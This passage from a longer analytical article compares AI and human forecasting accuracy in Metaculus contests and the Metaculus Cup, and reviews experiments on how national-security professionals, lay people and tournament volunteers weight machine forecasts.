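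One question can move these averages noticeably. Early in 2025 Metaculus asked whether one of its own bots would finish in the top 100 of that quarter's forecasting cup. Two of the bots were ranked 277th and 299th at the time, and the Pros put the probability at 0.7%. The AI systems put it at 81%, and a bot did finish in the top 100. The question gave the AI systems a 475-point advantage, enough to raise an average over 100 questions by nearly five points. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes this example and reports that the AI systems had not found the bots' current ranks. They did better than the Pros partly because they lacked this information, which was the most relevant to the question.

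By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. The interval for that contest does not overlap with the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Good Judgment still cited the Pros' large lead in its July 2026 reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, which is a fair description of the first four contests but not the fifth. Wilson's summer results were similarly close.

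The Pros looked much stronger when compared individually. When Metaculus ranked every forecaster on the spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every AI system. Metaculus warns that in such a list, someone is more likely to be in the wrong place by chance. Information sharing may also help explain the difference between the individual and team results. The Pros had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, so each Pro's final number probably already contained some of what the others knew. The AI systems saw neither the Pros' forecasts nor one another's. Combining forecasts helps most when they are independent, so the AI team had more to gain from it.

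### Plain models on the FutureEval leaderboard

These contests now belong to a programme called FutureEval, which also keeps a leaderboard of ordinary language models. Each model gets the same fixed prompt and recent news, and its score is roughly comparable to a peer score, with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at 0. In early 2026, the Pros scored 36.0, the community 22.4, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 19.5. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that models would pass the community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

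The leaderboard's 16-point gap between the Pros and the best model is consistent with the near-tie in the spring contest, because the leaderboard leaves out specialised systems, which by then were well ahead of plain models. Plain models from Metaculus had come first and second among all the bots in the first two quarters of 2025, but the best of them came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tried to account for specialised systems by extending the leaderboard's trend line by nine months, Metaculus's estimate of what a good forecasting system adds to a model. It arrived at a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, but noted that the nine-month estimate was getting old. The spring contest is better evidence, because it tested the specialised systems directly.

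The leaderboard is more informative about ordinary users. The community prediction beats the average participant by about 15 points, and in early 2026 the best plain model trailed the community prediction by about three. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but the model was very likely more accurate than a typical user. If Ana's record were average, she should have given the model's forecast more than half the weight.

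### What one cup can show

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition of about fifty questions, open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. In July Metaculus users put the chance of an AI system winning the summer cup at 15%. On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the cup. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system and estimated that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of systems from four startups that had raised more than $15m between them.

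Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters reliably. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation in which one forecaster always knew the true probability and another was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

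The best forecaster becomes less likely to win as a tournament adds entrants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

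For example, suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 0.25. Another entrant says 40% or 60% at random, and beats her if more than 55% of his guesses lean the right way. Over 50 questions, the chance of that is about 24%. With 20 such entrants guessing independently, at least one will almost certainly beat her. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate forecasters vary more, and a few beat the best by luck. Aldous points out that the model leaves out real entrants' tendency to read the same evidence and err in the same direction. The effect also weakened when even the best entrants made sizeable errors. The paradox is therefore probably milder in a real cup.

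The cup's standings suggest that luck plays a large part. By Astral Codex Ten's count in July, only two of the humans and two of the AI systems in the spring top ten were then in the summer top ten. One of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, and so has an obvious reason to play up recent cup placings, calls them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

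The September result still suggests that the good AI systems are well above the average entrant. AI systems were probably a small minority of the entrants, and if so, they would be very unlikely to take three of the top five places by luck alone. It is less clear that they are better than the best people, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. AI systems built on similar models also tend to do well or badly together, so three high places are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes. Liang's system was also leading Metaculus's separate AI-only tournament at the time. The spring edition of that tournament scored 297 questions, so a lead there is harder to get by luck.

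### Why the order changes

Whether humans or AI systems forecast better depends on the kind of question. In the spring contest, the AI team lost to the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but beat them on numerical ones (+3.5), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Astral Codex Ten guessed in July that AI systems were very slightly better in finance and the best humans very slightly better in everything else. In Lu's data, o3 scored worse on economics (0.135) than on politics (0.120), which seems to contradict that guess, but the experts' median score was also worse on economics, so those questions may have been harder. These contests include hardly any conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought that AI was still worse than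 top superforecasters on such questions.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. The cup's forecasts extend about four months ahead, and the spring contest's questions all resolved by May. Many institutions need forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over those longer periods, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. A person who defers to an AI forecast about 2032 because of its record in the cup is assuming, without a proper test, that the record carries over to long-range questions.

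Forecasts also depend on what information a forecaster can find and how often she looks for it. Lu's models had only short summaries. Newer systems can search for themselves. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board for one cup question, but that AI systems still fail to read some web pages that people can. The choice of search tool may matter less than expected. In the spring, Metaculus tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven different research set-ups, including no research at all, and could not distinguish most of their scores from one another.

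The cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which gives a system that checks every question daily an advantage over people whose jobs leave them less time to update. The contests with Pros score only the forecast standing when the question closes, which removes most of that advantage. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price, whereas Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems, so an AI system that is good at refining a human forecast will look better on ForecastBench.

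The ranking also depends on whether one compares individuals or teams. Against the Pro team in spring 2026, the top AI system alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten AI systems scored about −2. Adding many weaker systems made the AI team clearly worse again. None of these figures describes a Pro working alone who has not seen a colleague's forecast. Like a lone superforecaster on ForecastBench, she should probably give the AI forecast more weight than one would infer from the published human scores, including, in this case, the Pros' individual scores.

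## National-security professionals and lay people given the same advice

By 2026, a typical forecaster working alone should probably have been giving a good AI forecast at least half the weight. Psychologists were studying how much weight people actually give to machines long before language models could forecast. Their experiments used statistical models, or ordinary numbers they labelled as coming from an algorithm. One of these experiments, with US national-security professionals, provides much better evidence that experts ignore machine forecasts than that ignoring them makes experts less accurate, though researchers still cite it for both claims.

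### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict either how well MBA students had done, using their application data, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own). The model was more accurate in all five studies, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large. But participants who had watched the model make practice forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to avoid it.

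This paper doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers have often cited it as if it did. In the first study, participants who had seen no practice forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.7. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in the model at 2.5 and in themselves at 2.6.

Logg and colleagues studied people who had seen no results, and varied only the label on the advice. They found what they call algorithm appreciation. When participants guessed from a photograph how heavy a person was, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 if it was labeled as coming from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive.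 When 119 researchers in the field guessed the result of the attraction experiment, they expected the opposite on average. Logg and colleagues also reran the airline task without showing anyone the model's record, and 66% of participants preferred the model to themselves, while 88% preferred it to another participant.

The two findings are compatible. People initially trust an algorithm's advice more than a stranger's, then lose confidence in the algorithm when they see it make mistakes. Even an excellent AI will get many forecasts of world events wrong, and Ana may judge it more harshly for those mistakes than she would a colleague.

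It also matters who the human adviser is. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), an earlier version of the research, reported that participants preferred a human expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. That may not always hold. An MIT meta-analysis, summarised in National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), gives stock forecasting as a case where people readily choose AI over human experts.

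### The usual discount

People also give too little weight to good advice from humans, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice doesn't by itself show distrust of algorithms. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering about 17,000 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The best weight can be close to 0 for a bad adviser and close to 1 for a very good one, so people seem to adjust for quality in the right direction but not nearly enough. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Balakrishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern with algorithms, which people relied on too much when their own insight was worth more and too little when it was worth less.

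Psychologists have several explanations for the discount, and more than one may be right. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions that people stay anchored to their first estimate, and that they know the reasons behind their own number but not the adviser's. The second explanation fits a bare number from an algorithm well, but it should apply less to a language model that writes out its reasons.

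In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants whether the advice was the guess of one earlier participant or the output of an algorithm that used the guesses of 314. Participants gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's output 0.34. By the researchers' benchmark, the correct weights were 0.5 and 1. Participants relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but they also underweighted the algorithm by a larger amount.

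### Seventy professionals and 301 online workers

Experiment 4 in the same article compared 70 national-security professionals, mostly government staff and contractors, with 301 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. A US government employee who worked in national security recruited the professionals by sending the survey to professional email lists. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probabilities of three events, once before seeing the advice and once after.

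The advice on the man's weight was 163 lb, and he weighed 164 lb. The advice on the three events was the average forecast from a tournament on GJ Open. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of the tournament forecasters' predictions. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice (0 to 2) |
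|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 | 20% | No: it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK invokes Article 50, the formal start of Brexit, before 1 July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

Logg and colleagues show the average weights for each group and label in bar charts without printed numbers, but they note that the professionals' weights were below the 0.30 typical of such experiments. Lay people gave the advice more weight than professionals did (p < 0.001). The reported difference is 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60), but this figure seems to come from a conversion that assumes groups of equal size. The analysis included 282 lay people and 61 professionals, and with those numbers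 the same test result implies a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

Lay people moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals gave it little weight under either label, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The professionals therefore showed no special aversion to algorithms. They may still have had a mild preference for the algorithm that the experiment missed. With roughly 30 professionals per label, it had only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first photograph experiment.

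### Did ignoring the advice cost accuracy?

The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when participants thought the advice came from people, but the lay people's were more accurate when participants thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

The advice was poor. Anyone who had copied it on all three events would have scored 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% each time. Moving towards it could still have helped somebody whose own forecasts were worse. Suppose a participant begins with 70% for Tesla, 20% for the cyber sanctions and 30% for Article 50, which scores 1.08. Moving halfway towards the advice each time improves his score to 0.83. Another participant begins with 50% for everything and also moves halfway. Her score worsens from 0.50 to 0.55, entirely because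 of the cyber question. The article doesn't report how accurate the professionals' first forecasts were, so we can't tell which of these participants they resembled, but the data are public and somebody could check.

The results also depend on only three events. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have scored 0.18 on average instead of 0.68, and ignoring it would have looked like a much bigger mistake. If Tesla had sold another 3,771 cars, the advice would have scored 1.08, and the professionals might have looked right to ignore it. The significance tests account for the chance that other people would have answered differently, but not for the chance that other questions would have turned out differently.

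The scores don't fit the explanation very well. The label made no overall difference to accuracy, but the gap between the groups appeared only with the algorithm label (p = 0.042 for the interaction). Together, these results imply that professionals did worse when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. But they discounted the advice heavily in both cases, so discounting can't easily explain this difference. With about 35 professionals per label in this analysis, some of the difference may be due to chance differences in the quality of their initial forecasts.

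The professionals probably still should have moved further toward the advice. An average of many tournament forecasters is usually more accurate than one person, and the professionals had no way of knowing that this average would be badly wrong about the sanctions. But this argument rests on what is known about crowds, and Experiment 4 adds very little to it.

### Experts by occupation

Nobody had scored the professionals' past forecasts. They rated how often they forecast at work at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay group. The professionals' answers varied a lot, and some evidently did very little forecasting. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) nevertheless cites them as "professional forecasters with domain expertise", which makes them sound similar to the Pros on Metaculus.

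Research on similar officials gives little reason to assume that the professionals were unusually accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national-security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). ScienceBlog reports that the officials were more overconfident than the ordinary volunteers who took part in the Good Judgment Project. Two minutes of training improved the officials' judgements significantly, which suggests that nobody had taught them to think in probabilities.

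If the 70 professionals were like Friedman's officials, overconfidence might explain why they took so little advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, found that participants gave the AI less weight when they were more confident in their own first judgement. Overconfidence would make Logg and colleagues' conclusion more plausible, since overconfident people have more to gain from advice. Experiment 4 would then be better evidence about overconfident people than about people who forecast well. An experiment in a US intelligence tournament, which measured skill by accuracy, found the opposite pattern.

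The professionals were also seven years older on average than the lay group, and about 96% of them were men, compared with half of the lay group. These differences probably don't explain much, because Bailey and colleagues found that age and gender had no effect on the weight of advice. The prize was an iPad for one professional and $10 for one online worker. A more serious possibility is that the professionals' first forecasts were closer to the advice, which could have lowered their measured weights even if they were no more sceptical.

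Logg and colleagues chose the four tasks to amplify the difference in expertise between the groups. They expected professionals to feel more expert than lay people about sanctions and Brexit, but not about Tesla or the weight of a stranger in a photograph. If knowledge caused the discounting, professionals should have discounted advice more on the two political questions. If they discounted it just as much when estimating the stranger's weight, the cause was probably habit or confidence. The tests in the article pool all four tasks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

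### Professionals in other fields

There seems to be no direct replication of Experiment 4. The national-security experiment in Logg's 2017 paper appears to be an early report of the same experiment, not a second result. But professionals in other fields have behaved similarly. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which practising attorneys gave less weight than law students to a second opinion about jury verdicts. That opinion came from a person, which again suggests that professionals' reluctance to take advice is not mainly a reaction to machines.

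Radiologists are probably the most relevant comparison, because they work with probabilities and have used real AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* summarises work by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), who found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own, although both came partly from the same scan.

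The second mistake can make the first one worse. In the earlier example, where a person scores 0.10 and a machine scores 0.09, the best weight on the machine was 0.67 because their errors overlapped heavily. Someone who assumed the errors were unrelated would give it a weight of only 0.53. A forecaster who has read the same news as the AI could easily make this mistake and so defer too little to an AI slightly better than she is.

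Studies of ordinary users show a similar pattern, although they define expertise more loosely. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, people with less investment expertise moved further towards an AI's advice on every measure of behaviour. The more expert participants moved less even though they gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust, so stated trust is a poor guide to how far people follow an AI's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* uses "experts" for people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whether or not they are. That is close to a measure of confidence, and confident people would be expected to take less advice even if they had no skill.

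## Volunteers of high and low skill shown machine forecasts in a US intelligence tournament

Studies that identify experts by occupation or self-assessment tend to find that experts give little weight to machine advice. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) measured skill by accuracy instead and found the reverse of what Logg and colleagues found among national-security professionals. The more accurate half of their volunteers gave a statistical model about twice as much weight as the less accurate half did, though neither half gave it much. The more accurate half also seemed to know when the model was worth following, but the evidence for that is weaker.

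### A tournament with statistical models built in

The volunteers took part in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched it to test whether people and machines together could improve forecasts of elections, wars, disease outbreaks and economic indicators (IARPA, 2017). It ran for nearly three years. Each research team built its own platform, and the University of Southern California team called theirs SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events).

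Volunteers came from blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms. Some had practised in Good Judgment Open's *HFC Challenge*, a "pre-season" contest whose entrants could then register for the tournament. Volunteers received weekly emails and a place on a leaderboard, but no pay. A typical question was what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar would be on 29 June 2018. Each question had two to five possible answers, and forecasters divided 100% among them.

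Everyone in Abeliuk and colleagues' study saw a chart of the quantity's history. The researchers assigned volunteers at random either to see only the chart or to see a machine forecast as well, which appeared as a green line running on into the future with a shaded band for its 95% interval. The line came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. It updated itself as new data arrived but took no account of the news, and nobody told the volunteers to use it. (The article gives the length of the season as eight months in one place and about seven in another. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, who built the machine forecasts, date the trial from 7 March to 7 September 2018.)

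Most of the tournament's questions had no suitable data series, so they came without a chart or a machine forecast. Abeliuk and colleagues used 126 of these to measure skill. They ranked the volunteers by Brier score, adjusted for differences between questions, and split them at the median. Nobody could earn a good ranking by copying a machine forecast, because these questions didn't show one. But the "high-skill" group is only the better half of the volunteers, most of whom would not have qualified as superforecasters.

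### Inferring a first estimate that nobody recorded

SAGE never asked volunteers for a forecast before showing them the machine's, so the usual formula for the weight of advice doesn't work here. Abeliuk and colleagues filled the gap with the forecasts of the chart-only group, on the assumption that the other volunteers would have made similar ones had they not seen the machine's. They then modelled each forecast as

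final forecast = α × prior belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast.

The weight of advice is therefore 1 − α, so a high α means little deference.

If the prior beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the machine forecast is m, then the forecasts of people who saw the machine forecast should have mean αμ + (1 − α)m and standard deviation ασ. The more people follow the machine, the closer their average is to its forecast and the less their forecasts vary. For each question and skill level, the researchers found the α that made the actual forecasts most likely. They repeated this over successive stretches of at least a week and discarded any stretch with fewer than four forecasts from either group.

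Suppose the chart-only volunteers give some outcome an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the machine gives it 70%. Volunteers with an α of 0.85 who see the machine forecast should average

0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 70% = 44.5%,

with a standard deviation of 0.85 × 20 = 17 points. The researchers work backwards. They observe an average that is 4.5 points higher, out of a possible 30, and a spread that is 15% narrower, and conclude that α is 0.85.

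The forecasts did bunch together. Across all questions, the average variance was 0.073 in one group and 0.052 in the other. The article gives the larger figure for the volunteers who saw the machine forecasts, but it also says that seeing them reduced the variance, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. If so, the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.84, close to the average α of 0.86 that the researchers report.

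The method can underestimate deference when members of a group behave very differently from one another. Suppose that 15% of the volunteers in the example copy the machine and the other 85% ignore it. Their average is still 44.5%, but their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 21 points, which is wider than the chart-only group's. No α below 1 can produce a wider spread, so the best fit is a compromise at about 0.96. This gives the machine a weight of 0.04, although the average moved 0.15 of the distance to the machine's forecast. Himmelstein and Budescu found this all-or-nothing behaviour in other advice experiments. If it was more common in the less accurate half, that half's deference was greater than estimated.

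### The weights in each half

An average α of 0.86 means that forecasters gave the machine's forecast a weight of 0.14, less than half of what people typically give to advice from one other person. In a regression by Abeliuk and colleagues, with other influences at their average, the more accurate half of forecasters had an α of about 0.85 and so gave the machine a weight of about 0.15, while the less accurate half had an α of about 0.93 and gave it about 0.07.

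Those figures apply when the machine forecast didn't confirm what the volunteers already believed. A forecast counts as confirming only if it is closer to certainty than the group's own forecast, on the same side of 50%. If the group thinks a yes/no event is 60% likely, a machine forecast of 80% confirms that belief, but a forecast of 58% doesn't, even though it nearly agrees. Both halves moved more readily towards forecasts that confirmed their beliefs.

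The other main influence was helpfulness, the researchers' term for the percentage of chart-only forecasters whom the machine beat on that question in that period. The weights below follow from the published coefficients.

| Situation | Machine's weight, more accurate half | Machine's weight, less accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Not confirming, average helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Not confirming, helpfulness one standard deviation higher | 0.20 | 0.09 |
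| Not confirming, helpfulness one standard deviation lower | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Confirming, average helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The more skilled half of the volunteers gave the machine forecasts more weight than the less skilled half did in every row of the table. They gave them roughly twice the weight when the forecasts did not confirm the group's view, but the gap was much narrower when they did. The first case is arguably more interesting, because deferring then means giving up some certainty.

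When helpfulness rose by one standard deviation, α fell by 0.046 in the more skilled half and by 0.015 in the less skilled half. Abeliuk and colleagues say that skilled volunteers were about four times savvier, but these figures give a factor of three. The relative difference is smaller because the more skilled half already gave the machine twice as much weight. The fall in α increased that weight by about 30% for them and about 21% for the others.

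It is also unclear whether the two halves differed in this respect. Only the more accurate half's coefficient is significantly different from zero, but that doesn't mean the two coefficients are significantly different from each other. A rough calculation from the standard errors, treating the estimates as independent, gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference in savviness and p ≈ 0.34 for the difference in response to confirmation (0.044 against 0.076). The difference in overall weight is better supported, at about four standard errors. All of these calculations may overstate the significance of the differences, because the 526 data points include overlapping stretches of the same questions and the article mentions no correction for that.

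### Knowing when to follow

The more skilled half gave the machine's forecasts little weight, and even less when they were less helpful, so their extra deference looks selective. It is also hard to attribute to their distance from the machine's forecasts, because the researchers estimated separate priors for each half and included the distance between the machine's forecasts and those of the chart-only group in the regression.

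The volunteers could not have known the helpfulness score, which depends on how each question turned out, but they did have clues. ARIMA extends a line from past data, so anyone who had read about a surprise announcement would know that the line was out of date. The machine was also better at some subjects than others. On Beger and Ward's figures, which use the older Brier scale, it beat the volunteers at predicting counts of killings by Boko Haram (0.36 against 0.65) and of hacking incidents (0.23 against 0.52), events whose history is laborious to compile by hand. It did much worse than the volunteers on food prices (0.39 against 0.12). Each of these comparisons covers only two or three questions, but an attentive volunteer might have noticed the pattern.

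Forecasters who can spot a bad ARIMA forecast may not be able to spot a bad one from a language model. A language model can process the same news its users read, so they can't assume it has missed a recent event. Unlike the green line of an ARIMA forecast, it can also generate a plausible argument for its number, which might expose a mistake or make one more persuasive.

Part of the link between helpfulness and weight may come from the method. The researchers used the chart-only forecasts both to judge how helpful the machine was and to estimate the other volunteers' prior beliefs. Suppose that both groups believe an event is 50% likely, the machine forecasts 70%, and the event happens. If the few chart-only volunteers who forecast that week happen to average 40%, the machine beats more of them than it should, and the other volunteers, at 50%, appear to have moved a third of the way towards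 its forecast. Such chance differences must be common when a group contains as few as four forecasts. They ought to affect both halves, though, so they don't readily explain why the more skilled half responded more.

The reasons for the low weights are also uncertain. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that an α near 1 could mean that volunteers were confident in their own beliefs or that they distrusted the machine. Some may hardly have looked at the green line. The better half might have deferred more because they respected the machine more, or because they were more realistic about how wrong they could be. The difference matters for AI forecasts because a humble forecaster would probably defer to any decent source, whereas one who had assessed ARIMA in particular would assess each new machine separately.

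### Whether 0.14 was too little

Abeliuk told USC's Viterbi engineering school that the team had expected people to rely too much on the models but found that they relied too much on their own information. The researchers reach a more cautious conclusion in the article, where they simulated how accuracy would have changed if volunteers had used the machine differently. Giving its forecasts more weight across the board would have improved accuracy when they were good, but reduced it by a larger amount when they were bad. They therefore conclude that relying heavily on one's own beliefs was sensible without a strong reason to expect the machine to do better. Accuracy would have improved if volunteers had responded more strongly to the machine's helpfulness. Changing their response to confirmation would have made little difference, and mostly when the machine was poor.

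Beger and Ward's figures support the cautious reading. On questions with a machine forecast, the machine's error averaged 0.39 and the chart-only volunteers' error averaged 0.23. The formula for the best weight also requires the overlap between human and machine errors, which nobody has reported. The best weight on the machine was 0.31 if the overlap was 0.10, 0.14 if it was 0.20, and zero if it was 0.23 or more. These averages are approximate because people chose which questions to answer and how often, but the volunteers' actual weight is well within the range.

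The less accurate volunteers had more to gain from the machine but used it less, which fits an old worry that less skilled people don't recognize how much they don't know. For the more accurate volunteers, 0.15 might already have been enough deference. The study can show that the more accurate half deferred more, but not whether they deferred by the right amount.

### Were the two groups alike?

The method assumes that volunteers who saw only charts were comparable to those who saw machine forecasts. Random assignment should ensure this, and Abeliuk and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly people dropped out. But Beger and Ward's analysis of about three months of the same trial gives some reason to doubt that the groups were comparable. Their analysis also includes a third group, who saw neither charts nor machine forecasts.

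| What the volunteers could see | Average score, questions with a chart and machine forecast | Average score, questions with neither |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or machine forecasts | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Charts | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Charts and machine forecasts | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Volunteers who could see the machine forecasts did worst, but they trailed the chart-only group by just as much on questions that had no machine forecast. The gap therefore probably reflects differences in ability or effort between the groups, not the effect of the machine forecasts. Beger and Ward could not explain the pattern. They considered whether looking at charts might have taught people habits that carried over to other questions, but people who had made only a few forecasts did as well on those questions as people who had made many.

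If the volunteers shown the machine forecasts were less accurate than the chart-only group to begin with, their forecasts would sometimes be closer to a poor machine forecast, and this would wrongly appear as deference in the model. Splitting the volunteers by skill reduces this problem because it compares people with similar records on the questions that had no machine forecast, but a median split still leaves a wide range of ability in each half.

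Beger and Ward also looked at the ten questions on which the machine did better than every human group. Its scores were 55% better than the average across groups, while volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% worse than that average and chart-only volunteers scored 4% better. Anyone who gave the machine's forecasts a lot of weight on these questions would have done well, so evidently few of the volunteers who saw them gave them that much weight.

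For a question about Iraqi oil production, SAGE's software couldn't easily read the official figures, which were in PDF reports, so its chart used a substitute source that pointed to the wrong answer. Volunteers who saw only the chart still scored 0.07, where lower is better, while those who also saw the machine forecast scored 0.45. Uncritical deference doesn't readily explain the worse score, because the machine itself scored 0.25 and copying it would have been an improvement. The comparison rests on only five forecasts from the chart-only volunteers and 21 from the others, which is too few to settle anything.

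### Reputation and difficulty

Abeliuk and colleagues write that volunteers trusted the machine less after it had performed poorly. In their model, the machine's reputation has a coefficient of −0.021 on α, and a lower α means more weight on the machine's forecast. The coefficient matches the finding under the definition in the methods section, where reputation is the negative of the machine's average Brier score, so higher is better. The results section instead defines reputation as the average Brier score itself, which would mean that people gave the machine more weight as its record got worse.

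A record one standard deviation better raised the machine's weight by only 0.02, and even this small effect may not reflect reputation. The measure averages the machine's scores on every question that had resolved before the current one opened, so it depends only on the date the current question opened. Beger and Ward report that the forecasting software had bugs, especially early in the season, which the team fixed as it went along. Volunteers might have followed the machine more later in the season because its current forecasts looked more sensible, without keeping track of its past ones.

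The paper contradicts itself about difficult questions. According to the results section, volunteers gave the machine less weight when questions were harder, but according to the discussion, they took its advice only in certain situations, "when the task is difficult". The regression supports the results section, since its coefficient for difficulty is positive (about 0.02), which means a higher α and less weight on the machine. The confusion may come from a separate measure, uncertainty, which is how much the chart-only forecasts varied. Its coefficient is negative, so volunteers may have relied on the machine slightly more when those forecasts varied more. Both effects are small and only marginally significant.

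### The second trial

The competition's second trial ran from April to November 2019 and used paid Mechanical Turk workers instead of volunteers. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* that seeing machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The 2018 result was similar but rested on a different kind of evidence. For the second trial, they compared the distribution of standardised scores in each group, where 0 was average and lower was better. At the 25th percentile, towards the accurate end, people who saw charts and ARIMA forecasts scored −0.537, and people who saw only charts scored −0.472. The group means were almost the same, at 0.039 and 0.051.

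A good score at the 25th percentile is weaker evidence of skill than a record on 126 other questions. The scores of those who saw the machine forecasts were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.99 for those who did not. If the forecasts merely made people bolder, good scores would get better and bad ones worse, so the 25th percentile would improve even if skilled people had not used the machine more wisely. The median worker in a separate group, which used a different website and had neither charts nor machine forecasts, did better than the median worker in either of these groups.

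SAGE also let 199 of the workers choose between models and adjust their settings, because earlier research suggested that people accept an algorithm more readily when they have some control over it. The workers rarely used these options. Half an hour of training in probability and when to trust a model had more effect. Trained workers were more accurate by about half a standard deviation, though it is unclear which part of the training was responsible.

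At the end of the programme, IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page reported a 10% gain in accuracy over human-only forecasting. SAGE achieved about that in the second trial, when its best combined forecast scored 0.307 and the best human-only one scored 0.340. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season and found that a better way of combining the human-only group's forecasts accounted for 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own workers, many of whom had seen the machine forecasts, brought this to 97%, and including the machine forecasts themselves supplied the remaining 3%. The machine forecasts may also have helped indirectly by influencing the workers who saw them. Those workers' combined forecasts were 6% better than those of workers who had not seen them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

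### A rule that needs no deference

An organisation that doubts its forecasters' ability to weigh a machine's advice can use a fixed rule instead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule for yes/no questions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The machine in effect has one vote out of three, so at least one person has always chosen the final answer.

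If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

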